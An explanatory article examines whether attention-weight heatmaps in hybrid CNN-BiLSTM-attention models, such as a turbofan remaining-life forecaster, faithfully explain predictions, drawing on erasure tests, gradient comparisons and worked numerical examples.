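# Attention Weights as Explanations of Decisions in Hybrid Deep Learning Models

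## Hybrid models, attention weights and what it means for an input to matter

An attention weight is a number that a neural network computes for one part of its input. It sets that part's share of the summary from which the network produces its output. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so a designer can colour each part of the input by its weight and show users a heatmap. Decision-support systems often do this. When they raise an alarm about a patient, classify a heartbeat or forecast a machine failure, they display the hours, samples or readings with the largest weights beside the output. It is natural for a user to take the highlighted parts as the reason for the output.

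Whether the user is right depends partly on how the model works and partly on what counts as a reason. Many of these systems are hybrid models, which are neural networks that combine different kinds of component, typically a convolutional or recurrent encoder followed by attention. The encoder turns the raw inputs into vectors, and the attention weights apply to those vectors, so they apply only indirectly to the readings the user sees on the screen.

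### A model that forecasts engine failure

*Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction* (Abdullah, 2026) describes a hybrid of this kind. The model estimates a jet engine's remaining useful life (RUL), which is the number of operating cycles (roughly, flights) left before it fails. The data come from a NASA simulation of turbofan engines in which one part, the high-pressure compressor, slowly wears out. The model is trained on 100 simulated engines that run until they fail and tested on another 100 whose records stop at various points before failure.

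The simulation records 21 sensor readings and three operating settings for every cycle. Abdullah drops the seven sensors whose readings never change, leaving 17 variables, and rescales each variable to between 0 and 1, with 0 as the lowest value in the training data. The model receives 30 consecutive cycles at once, as a grid of 30 rows and 17 columns. Each row is one step, or position, in the input sequence.

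The model first applies two convolutions. A convolution slides a small set of learned multipliers, called a filter, along the sequence and computes a weighted sum of the values it covers at each position. Here each filter has width 3, so it covers a cycle and its two neighbours, and it can learn to respond to a local pattern such as one sensor rising while another falls. The first convolution has 64 filters and the second has 128, and padding at the ends keeps the sequence 30 steps long. Together they turn the 30 by 17 grid into a 30 by 128 grid.

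A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, then processes this sequence one step at a time, updating a memory as it goes. At each step, learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the memory to output. The model uses a bidirectional LSTM, which consists of two LSTMs, one running from the oldest cycle to the newest and the other running backwards. Each produces 128 numbers per step. Joining the two outputs gives a vector of 256 numbers for every cycle, the hidden state $H(t)$, which may contain information from other cycles as well as its own. The convolutions and the LSTM together make up the encoder.

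Attention turns the 30 hidden states into one vector. For each step the model computes a score, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the hidden states in proportion to their weights:

$$e(t) = w_2^{\top}\tanh(W_1 H(t) + b)$$

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\exp e(t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{30}\exp e(k)}, \qquad c = \sum_{t=1}^{30}\alpha(t)\,H(t)$$

The matrix $W_1$ and the offset $b$ reduce the 256 numbers of a hidden state to 64, the function tanh maps each of those to a value between −1 and 1, and the vector $w_2$ combines them into the single score $e(t)$. Training sets $W_1$, $b$ and $w_2$. The attention weight of cycle $t$ is $\alpha(t)$, and $c$ is the context vector, which also has 256 numbers. The readout is the final layers, which turn the context vector into an output. In this model they reduce it to 64 numbers, then 32, then one, which is the forecast number of cycles.

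Overestimates are the dangerous errors, since an airline that trusts one may fly an engine past its safe life. Abdullah therefore trains the model with a penalty that grows faster for overestimates than for underestimates. The penalty is 6.39 for a forecast 20 cycles too high and 3.66 for one 20 cycles too low.

The paper's figures should be read with some caution because several are inconsistent. The typical error (root mean squared) is 17.52 cycles in the results but 19.34 in the discussion, and the safety score, where lower is better, is 922 in one place and 1,167 in another. The predictions are also about one cycle too high on average, although the penalty was supposed to discourage overestimates. The size of the model is uncertain too, since the layers as described add up to about 327,000 adjustable parameters, while the paper states 720,000. These problems don't affect the equations,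 which are clear and quite ordinary for the field.

### Where the attention formulas come from

The softmax converts scores into weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, so an attention weight measures a step only relative to the other steps in the same window.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced this kind of attention for translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. The 2014 design kept a hidden state for every source word and computed a fresh weighted sum of them for each word of the translation. The score for source word $j$ when writing word $i$ was

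$$e_{ij} = v^{\top}\tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden state of the source word and $s_{i-1}$ is the state of the part of the network that writes the translation. Because the formula adds the two terms before applying tanh, researchers call it additive attention. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 17.82 to 26.75.

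The jet-engine model produces one number rather than a sequence of words, so there is no changing state $s$ to compare the cycles with, and the term $W s_{i-1}$ drops out. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) drops the same term to adapt additive attention to models that have only hidden states. The remaining scoring rule is fixed after training, and the model applies it to every cycle of every engine.

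The other common formula is scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each step has a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The model takes the dot product of a query (a row of $Q$) with every key to get the scores, and the softmax turns those scores into weights on the values. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, the length of the vectors. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original Transformer, the scores would have a standard deviation of 8, and the softmax would typically put nearly all the weight on one step, leaving almost no gradient for training. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$ before the softmax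 brings their standard deviation back to 1.

The Transformer dropped recurrence, but hybrid models that keep it also use the Transformer's scaled dot-product attention. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) puts this attention on top of a bidirectional recurrent encoder, with one set of weights over sensors and another over a window of 30 cycles.

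People have read attention weights as explanations from the start. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs to see "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important", although the same paper describes each hidden state as holding information about the whole sentence. Vaswani and colleagues were more cautious, saying that attention might make models more interpretable as a side benefit.

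### The claim about the heatmaps

Abdullah keeps the 30 weights from each forecast and draws them as a heatmap. According to the paper, maintenance engineers can use it to "identify specific time steps driving each per-engine RUL prediction". Such claims are common. The 2025 turbofan paper describes its weights over time in a similar way. In *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say that attention in their convolution, LSTM and attention model emphasises the diagnostically important stretches of a heartbeat and so improves interpretability.

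To say that cycle 28 "drives" a forecast is to make a causal claim. It implies that different readings at cycle 28 would have changed the forecast noticeably, and that different readings at a cycle with a tiny weight would have changed it less. Abdullah runs no experiment to test this. The evidence is heatmaps for five test engines, and in all five the most recent five to ten cycles have the largest weights. Abdullah judges this correct because wear accelerates towards failure, so late cycles should be the most informative.

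That is unsatisfying, partly because the test records break off at varying distances from failure, so the latest cycles in a window may not belong to the final phase of wear. And if every engine gets much the same heatmap, it is hard to see how the heatmap could explain why the model predicts 20 more cycles for one engine and 110 for another. A more basic problem is that the comparison leaves out the forecast, so the weights could match an engineer's expectations perfectly even if the output depended mostly on something else.

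### Three ways to measure influence

Testing the claim requires a measure of influence, meaning how much the model's output depends on a given input according to a stated procedure. The choice of procedure matters because sensible procedures give different results.

The simplest procedure, leave-one-out, is to remove one input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. A network that takes 30 rows of input cannot run on 29, so in practice removing an input means replacing it with a reference value, often zero.

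Gradient attribution is a more local method that measures the output's rate of change with respect to each input, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, at the input's actual value. It takes little compute, but it can miss much of an input's influence where the output is locally flat. The jet-engine model may well have such a region because its training labels never exceed 130 cycles. For a healthy engine, small changes in the readings could leave the forecast near that limit, while large changes would lower it.

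Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the reference values, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when input $i$ has its turn. The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value of $i$. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods,

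$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs already switched on, and $v(S)$ is the output with only those switched on. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating these values.

A model with two inputs is enough to show how the three differ. Suppose its output is the product $f = x_1 x_2$ and the reference is zero. With inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 6.

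| Procedure | Influence of $x_1 = 2$ | Influence of $x_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out assigns 6 to each input, a total of 12 for an output of 6. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and vice versa, so the smaller input gets the higher score. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders. The first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6, so each input gets 3.

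The results differ because the procedures measure different things, and they also depend on the choice of reference. If the reference is (2, 0), $x_1$ is already at its reference value, so leave-one-out and the Shapley value both assign 0 to $x_1$ and all 6 to $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey use a similar product to argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

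Choosing a reference is difficult for the jet engine because, after rescaling, a row of zeros represents a cycle in which all 17 variables are at their lowest values in the training set, rather than missing data. Perhaps no engine was ever in that condition. Replacing the cycle with a typical one, or with one that fits the neighbouring cycles, would be a different test and could rank the cycles differently. Any finding that attention weights agree or disagree with influence is therefore about influence as measured by a particular procedure and reference.

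### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that forecasts rain. Its explanation for a forecast could be atmospheric pressure and cloud formations, or it could be that the god of thunder is angry. Most people would prefer the first explanation. But if the system really did base its forecasts on the god of thunder, only the second is faithful, and the system's designer urgently needs to know that.

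An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful does more harm than one that is faithful but implausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a convincing but false explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

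They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

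By this standard, Abdullah's comparison with the physics of wear tests only plausibility. Such comparisons are common. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which parts of the input matter more than others, and these claims can be false. An erasure test checks them by removing inputs in the order the explanation ranks them and recording how soon the output changes. On the jet-engine model, one could replace the five cycles that have the largest weights, note the change in the forecast, and then do the same with five cycles that have small weights. If the forecast changed just as much the second time,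 the heatmap would have failed the test.

A good result would still not be proof. Heatmaps of this sort assume that each part of the input contributes independently, and even the product $x_1 x_2$ breaks that assumption. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the broader point that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found. They wanted researchers to ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

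### When a correct answer comes too late

How much is enough depends partly on the time available for checking. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, define time-critical situations as those in which the expected value of an outcome falls as action is delayed. The loss can take different shapes. A patient bleeding into the abdomen after an injury loses something with every minute, which they call urgency. With a deadline, delay costs little or nothing up to a certain moment and a great deal after it, so a correct answer that arrives late has lost most of its value. They measure the expected cost of delayed action as

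$$\mathrm{ECDA}(t) = \max_A EU(A,t_0) - \max_A EU(A,t)$$

that is, the expected utility of the best action taken now, at $t_0$, minus that of the best action still available at time $t$.

A jet-engine forecast of 90 remaining cycles leaves time for an inspection and a second opinion, but there is very little time for either when the forecast is two cycles and the aircraft is due to depart.

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes a harder case, a system that NASA's Mission Control began using in 1993 to help engineers watch the Space Shuttle's thrusters. If something went wrong while an engine was firing, an engineer had to decide whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry point out that a computer can easily display information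 it already holds, but people need time to read it. By their measure, showing extra information has no value if it would not change the best action, and it can do net harm once reading time is taken into account.

An explanation has to fit inside the same time limit. This includes the explanation latency, which is the time between the model's output and its explanation being ready, and the time somebody takes to read the explanation. Attention weights have very low latency because the model must compute them anyway to produce a forecast. For the 30 cycles of the jet-engine window, leave-one-out takes 30 further runs of the model, and exact Shapley values would take about a billion.

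## How the encoder spreads one input over many attended steps

An attention weight multiplies a hidden state, but users see it drawn over an input. In Abdullah's jet-engine model, a heatmap with one coloured cell per cycle shows the weight on the hidden state $H(28)$ as if it were a weight on the readings from cycle 28. This would be fair if $H(28)$ depended only on cycle 28.

### How far each hidden state reaches

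It depends on a good deal else. After the first convolution, the output at position $t$ depends on cycles $t-1$, $t$ and $t+1$. The second convolution combines three neighbouring outputs of the first, and the outer two bring in cycles $t-2$ and $t+2$. After both convolutions, then, each position depends on five cycles. (At the ends of the window it is fewer. Position 30 depends only on cycles 28 to 30, because there is nothing but padding beyond.)

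The bidirectional LSTM widens this to the whole window. At position 12, the forward LSTM has processed positions 1 to 12, which together depend on cycles 1 to 14. The backward LSTM has processed positions 30 down to 12, which depend on cycles 10 to 30. The hidden state joins the two, so at this and every other position it can depend on all 30 cycles.

This also means that the readings from cycle 12 can affect all 30 hidden states. They enter the context vector by 30 routes, each with its own weight, and $\alpha(12)$ applies to only one of them. To find out how much cycle 12 mattered, an engineer would have to add up its contributions through all 30 routes.

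### A three-step example

Reach only sets a limit on the mixing. How much damage mixing can do to a heatmap is easier to see in a tiny encoder that processes three numbers and carries 90% of its previous state forward each time, so that $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.9x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_3 = 0.81x_1 + 0.9x_2 + x_3$$

Let the attention weights be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and hold them fixed. The weighted sum is

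$$c = 0.1h_1 + 0.2h_2 + 0.7h_3 = 0.847x_1 + 0.83x_2 + 0.7x_3$$

| Step | Attention weight | Coefficient of the input in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The order of influence is the reverse of the order of the weights. A heatmap would give step 3 seven times the weight of step 1, yet a one-unit change in $x_1$ changes the sum more than a one-unit change in $x_3$. Of $x_1$'s total effect of 0.847, only 0.1 comes through its own hidden state, while 0.18 comes through $h_2$ and 0.567 through $h_3$. About two thirds of the first input's effect therefore appears on the heatmap under step 3.

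The reversal depends on how much of its state the encoder carries forward. If it kept 50% instead of 90%, the coefficients would be 0.375, 0.55 and 0.7, in the same order as the weights. With these weights, the order reverses completely only if the encoder keeps more than about 88%. The heatmap is therefore this wrong only when the encoder has a long memory, but that is a common reason for choosing an LSTM.

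The example also suggests another reading of Abdullah's heatmaps, where the latest cycles have the largest weights. The forward LSTM's late states can summarize all the earlier cycles, so the heatmaps would look the same whether the forecast depended more on late wear or on how the sensors had drifted since cycle 1.

### How much trained encoders mix

An LSTM can learn to discard most of what it has processed, so the amount of mixing in a trained model has to be measured. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured it in text classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM. For each hidden state, they computed how quickly its length changed with each input word, converted these rates into shares that sum to 1, and took the entropy of the shares. They scaled the entropy so that 0 means one word has all the influence on the state and 1 means every word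 has equal influence.

The averages were 0.71 for long film reviews, 0.75 for newsgroup posts and 0.93 for single sentences from film reviews. In a 20-word sentence, an even split among about 16 of the words would give 0.93. The measure is local and ignores changes in the vector's direction, but the values are far above the near-zero values that would justify a heatmap with one cell per word.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, approached the mixing from the output side. Their classifiers had a linear readout, and because attention weights sum to 1, the score for the whole text is then a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get alone:

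$$W\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

They could therefore ask what the model would output if all the attention went to one word. In an example sentence from a film review, the states of most words, neutral ones included, gave nearly the same probability as the full model. Averaged over correctly classified texts, a single state gave the right class a probability of 0.71 for film-review sentences and 0.89 for news topics, but only 0.57 for the type of anaemia in hospital records, where 0.5 would be a coin toss. The leakage evidently varies a lot between tasks. (The jet-engine readout has non-linear layers, so the equation doesn't hold exactly there.)

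If all the hidden states were identical, the context vector would be the same whatever the attention weights were. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how close LSTM encoders come to this by averaging the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states in the text. The average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On records for diagnosing diabetes it was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for vectors pointing in random directions.

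Mohankumar and colleagues also found that punctuation received 28.6% of the attention in Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, although it made up 11.0% of the tokens. They thought this was probably because the hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence. If so, a high weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence's content rather than the punctuation itself.

### Comparing the weights with gradients

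The evidence above does not directly show that mixing weakens the agreement between weights and influence. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) provides the best evidence on this point by comparing encoders that mix information across steps with one that cannot. Its 12 text tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting adverse drug reactions in tweets, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about short stories, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The average text length ranged from 8 words to more than 2,000 across tasks.

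The main models in "Attention is not Explanation" use additive attention on top of a bidirectional LSTM, which mixes information across words. Another version, called "average", passes each word's vector through a small layer separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word. For every test text, the paper ranks the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, then compares the rankings.

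Their measure of agreement, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of all word pairs in the text that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Setting ties aside, a $\tau$ of 0.35 means that the rankings agree on about two pairs in three.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, non-mixing | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
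|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.32 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.41, 0.45 |
| Hockey or baseball post | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.20 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | 0.68 | −0.01 |

Where the table has two numbers, they are the averages for the two output classes. The non-mixing encoder had the higher correlation on all 12 tasks. It was about as accurate as the LSTM at classification but much worse at question answering, so the last row is a less even comparison than the others.

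There is a complication in how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. An input can affect the context vector in two ways, by changing the hidden states and by changing the weights:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} + \sum_t \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_i}\,h_t$$

They cut the gradient at the attention layer, which removes the second sum. They did this because a heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they wanted to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while those weights stayed the same. The three-step example above also holds its weights fixed.

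The choice gives too small a gradient to a word that matters mainly because it shifts attention towards other words. In the non-mixing model, $h_t$ depends only on $x_t$, so the first sum shrinks to the single term $\alpha_i\,\partial h_i/\partial x_i$. The gradient is the attention weight multiplied by another factor, so part of the high correlation follows from the arithmetic. In the LSTM model, every word's gradient combines the weights of many steps, so that link is lost.

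Leave-one-out is a useful check because it lets the weights change too. The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out was still about 0.375 higher for the non-mixing encoder than for the LSTM, so cutting the gradient does not fully explain the difference between encoders.

The low LSTM numbers are harder to interpret by themselves. Kendall's $\tau$ counts every pair of words equally, and in a 2,000-word record most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter, so noise in their ranking can lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but replied that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. The one exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another.

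The choice of measure still makes a large difference. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which gives a few large values more weight than many tiny ones. For an ordinary LSTM, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on the film-review sentences and 0.16 on the questions that need two facts.

A more basic objection is that gradients are not a ground truth about a model either. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with five newer attribution methods. On LSTM models, those methods had an average $\tau$ of 0.43 with one another and 0.18 with attention. On DistilBERT, a small Transformer, they agreed less with one another (0.11) than with attention (0.17), so by this test almost any of them could be called unfaithful. Neely and colleagues concluded that people should stop judging explanations by their agreement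 with other explanations.

That seems right for a single low correlation. It does less damage to the comparison between encoders, where the procedure stays the same and the agreement rises sharply once mixing becomes impossible. (Jain and Wallace also shuffled and replaced the weights to see whether the output would change, which is a separate test.)

### Removing attended states until the decision changes

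A low correlation with inputs might mean that the weights rank the hidden states badly, or that they rank them well but the states don't correspond to inputs. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the first possibility at the attention layer. They took a trained text classifier, set the weight of one or more hidden states to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to 1 again, and ran the readout. The rescaling keeps the context vector from shrinking in a way that never happened in training.

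This removes a hidden state rather than an input. In the three-step example, erasing $h_3$ leaves weights of 1/3 and 2/3 on the other two states. The third input disappears from the sum, but the coefficient of the first input rises from 0.847 to 0.933.

Serrano and Smith trained 24 models on four datasets, one of questions sorted into ten topics and three of reviews sorted by rating. Half the models had a single layer of attention over all the words in a text. The others first combined words into sentences, then applied a final layer of attention to the sentences. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder and with no encoder. The convolutional encoder covered each word and two neighbours on either side, the same five-step span as the convolutions before the LSTM in the jet-engine model.

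The simplest test was to erase only the state with the largest weight. In the sentence-level recurrent models, this changed the decision for roughly 9% to 14% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Those models usually attended to ten or fewer sentences, so it is surprising that erasing the top one so seldom changed the decision. Some of this probably has little to do with the encoder, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it.

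The attention weights carried some information. Erasing the state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random one, and the exceptions tended to occur when the two weights were close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

In the second test, Serrano and Smith erased states one at a time, in order of importance, until the decision changed. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

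Ranking states by attention weight often worked better than random order, but ranking them by gradient worked better still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone. However, the raw weights were better than the gradient alone at picking a single decisive state in 14 of the 24 models, so the gradient's advantage was mainly in finding groups of states.

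The number of hidden states that had to be removed to change a decision depended heavily on the encoder. In the word-level recurrent models, removing a large share of a text's hidden states often left the decision unchanged, even though there were typically hundreds of states and only a few had sizeable weights. Decisions changed after far fewer removals with the convolutional encoder, and after fewer still without any encoder. In the models without an encoder, the attention weights also ranked the states about as well as the gradients did, or better.

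This fits the idea that a recurrent encoder copies the evidence from a few words into many states, so that much of it remains when some of those states are erased. Recurrent and convolutional encoders differed much less in the sentence-level models, presumably because two neighbouring sentences on either side already cover most of a short document.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The models without encoders were generally less accurate, and random order also did better in them, which suggests that their decisions were easier to overturn regardless of what was removed. Still, the jet-engine model applies attention to the output of a bidirectional LSTM, so the results from recurrent models are the relevant ones.

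### Later tests of the same findings

Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the erasure test with their own LSTM models and got a similar result. On several datasets, they had to erase many states before the decision changed. When they altered the encoder to make its states less alike, decisions changed after fewer erasures and the weights matched gradients more closely. This is fairly direct evidence that similar states were part of the problem. Question answering was an exception, because even the ordinary LSTM's weights tended to fall on the answer itself, and erasing it changed the output quickly.

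The strongest evidence for attention from this period is in Madsen, Meade and colleagues' *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They used the same kind of LSTM model as Jain and Wallace and eight of the same datasets, but masked the input words themselves. They masked the highest-ranked 10% of words, retrained the model on the masked texts, ranked the remaining words again, and repeated this until no words were left. Retraining gets the model used to masked text, and ranking again catches words that had been redundant until their duplicates were masked.

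Their score is 0 if masking by rank hurts performance no more than masking at random, and 100 if performance immediately drops to its lowest level. On the diabetes records, attention scored 66.5, the gradient 57.4, and integrated gradients 11.4. Integrated gradients is a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except the film-review sentences, where it scored 15.7 and integrated gradients scored 37.8.

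These results are compatible with low rank correlations if attention weights are highest on the few most important words but rank the rest poorly. Madsen and colleagues did find that performance tended to drop most when the first 10% or 20% of words were masked. But the test trains a new model at every stage, so it evaluates a type of model on a type of task. It cannot check the heatmap a user sees for one decision by one trained model.

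More recent work extends both the method and the gradient result to time series. *CVTA* (2026) applies Serrano and Smith's procedure to a model that forecasts irregular time series, setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the rest. The forecasts became substantially and consistently less accurate, so the weights passed this test. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found that attention maps weighted by gradients gave the most faithful explanations across its models and tasks on hospital data, much as the product of gradient and weight had for text in 2019.

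The evidence for jet engines is less favourable. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated engines as Abdullah, also in windows of 30 cycles, and replaced the 20% of individual readings that each explanation ranked highest with their training averages. This moved an LSTM's forecast by about 35 cycles for integrated gradients and for a form of leave-one-out, but by about 13 for attention.

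Some of the gap may reflect the difference between the networks, because the attention weights came from a small Transformer rather than from the LSTM. Attention was also at a disadvantage because it gives one weight per cycle. Its top 20% covered every sensor in six cycles, while the other methods could pick out single sensors at single moments. Abdullah's weights have the same limitation, and Nguyen and colleagues advise engineers not to use attention weights to identify a sensor.

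## How size and sign separate a weight from its effect on the output

Mixing by the encoder is only one reason a heatmap can mislead. Even if every hidden state held information only about its own step, the attention weight could still be a poor guide to that step's effect on the output. The effect also depends on the hidden state that the weight multiplies, which can push the output up or down by a large or small amount.

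### Weight times score

The simplest case is one layer of attention followed by a linear readout $w$. As in Tutek and Šnajder's classifiers, the output is then a weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get alone:

$$f = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i, \qquad s_i = w^{\top}h_i$$

The step's score $s_i$ is a different number from its attention score $e(i)$, which goes into the softmax. The product $\alpha_i s_i$ is the step's contribution, and the contributions add up to the output.

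Imagine a hospital model that attends to three hours of patient data and sounds an alarm when its output is above zero.

| Hour | Attention weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The output is −0.04, so there is no alarm. Hour 3 pushed strongly towards an alarm, and hour 2 pushed slightly harder against one. Hour 1 contributed almost nothing, and only in favour of an alarm. But a nurse who looked at the heatmap would attribute the result to hour 1, because it has twice the weight of hour 2 and six times that of hour 3. Hours 2 and 3, which the nurse would presumably want to know about, have the palest colours. No choice of colours could show that they pushed in opposite directions, because attention weights are never negative.

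### Removing a step and rescaling the rest

A contribution is not the same as the effect of removing a step. When Serrano and Smith's erasure procedure removes step $i$, the other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha_i)$, and the new output is

$$f_{-i} = \frac{f-\alpha_i s_i}{1-\alpha_i}$$

and subtracting it from the old one gives the effect of the removal:

$$f - f_{-i} = \frac{\alpha_i\,(s_i - f)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

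For the three hours, this comes to 0.21, −0.84 and 0.56. Removing hour 2 raises the output from −0.04 to 0.80 and sets off the alarm. Removing hour 1, which has the most weight, lowers the output to −0.25, and removing hour 3 lowers it to −0.60.

The bracket $(s_i - f)$ means that a step matters only as far as its score differs from the output. The effect also equals $\alpha_i(s_i - f_{-i})$, so removing a step amounts to replacing its score with the weighted average of the others. The effect can therefore have the opposite sign from the step's contribution, $\alpha_i s_i$. For example, if two steps have weights 0.9 and 0.1 and scores 2 and 12, the output is 3. The step with score 2 contributes 1.8 of that, so it appears to be the main support, but removing it raises the output from 3 to 12. The step raises the output relative to a score of zero but lowers it relative to the other step's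 score, and both descriptions are correct.

Another weakness of contributions is that they depend on where the designer puts the model's constants. Because the weights sum to 1, a designer could add 1 to every score in the hospital model and subtract 1 at the end without changing any output. The contributions would become 0.66, −0.3 and 0.6, and hour 1 would now have the largest. The effects of removal would stay the same, since they depend only on differences between scores.

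The weights do not affect the output when the hidden states are identical, or when the hidden states differ but their scores are identical. If $s_i = s$ for every step, the output is $s\sum_i\alpha_i = s$, whatever the weights. More generally, the output lies between the lowest and the highest score, so the weights can change it only slightly when the scores are close together. The similar hidden states that Mohankumar and colleagues found in LSTM encoders make close scores more likely.

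The removal formula also helps in judging erasure tests. The factor $\alpha_i/(1-\alpha_i)$ is 1.5 for a weight of 0.6 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01, so removing a step with a tiny weight can hardly change the output unless its score is extreme. In the test on irregular time series, *CVTA* also removed the three least attended variables, and the mean squared error fell by only 0.000011. If those weights were close to zero, the formula would predict a similarly small change. Removing the most attended variables is the more informative half of the test.

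### Weighting by the length of the vector

One correction keeps the weight but takes account of the size of what it multiplies. In a Transformer, attention adds up transformed vectors $u_j$, each of which comes from an input vector by way of learned matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each input's share by the length of the weighted vector:

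$$\lVert \alpha_j u_j \rVert = \alpha_j \lVert u_j \rVert$$

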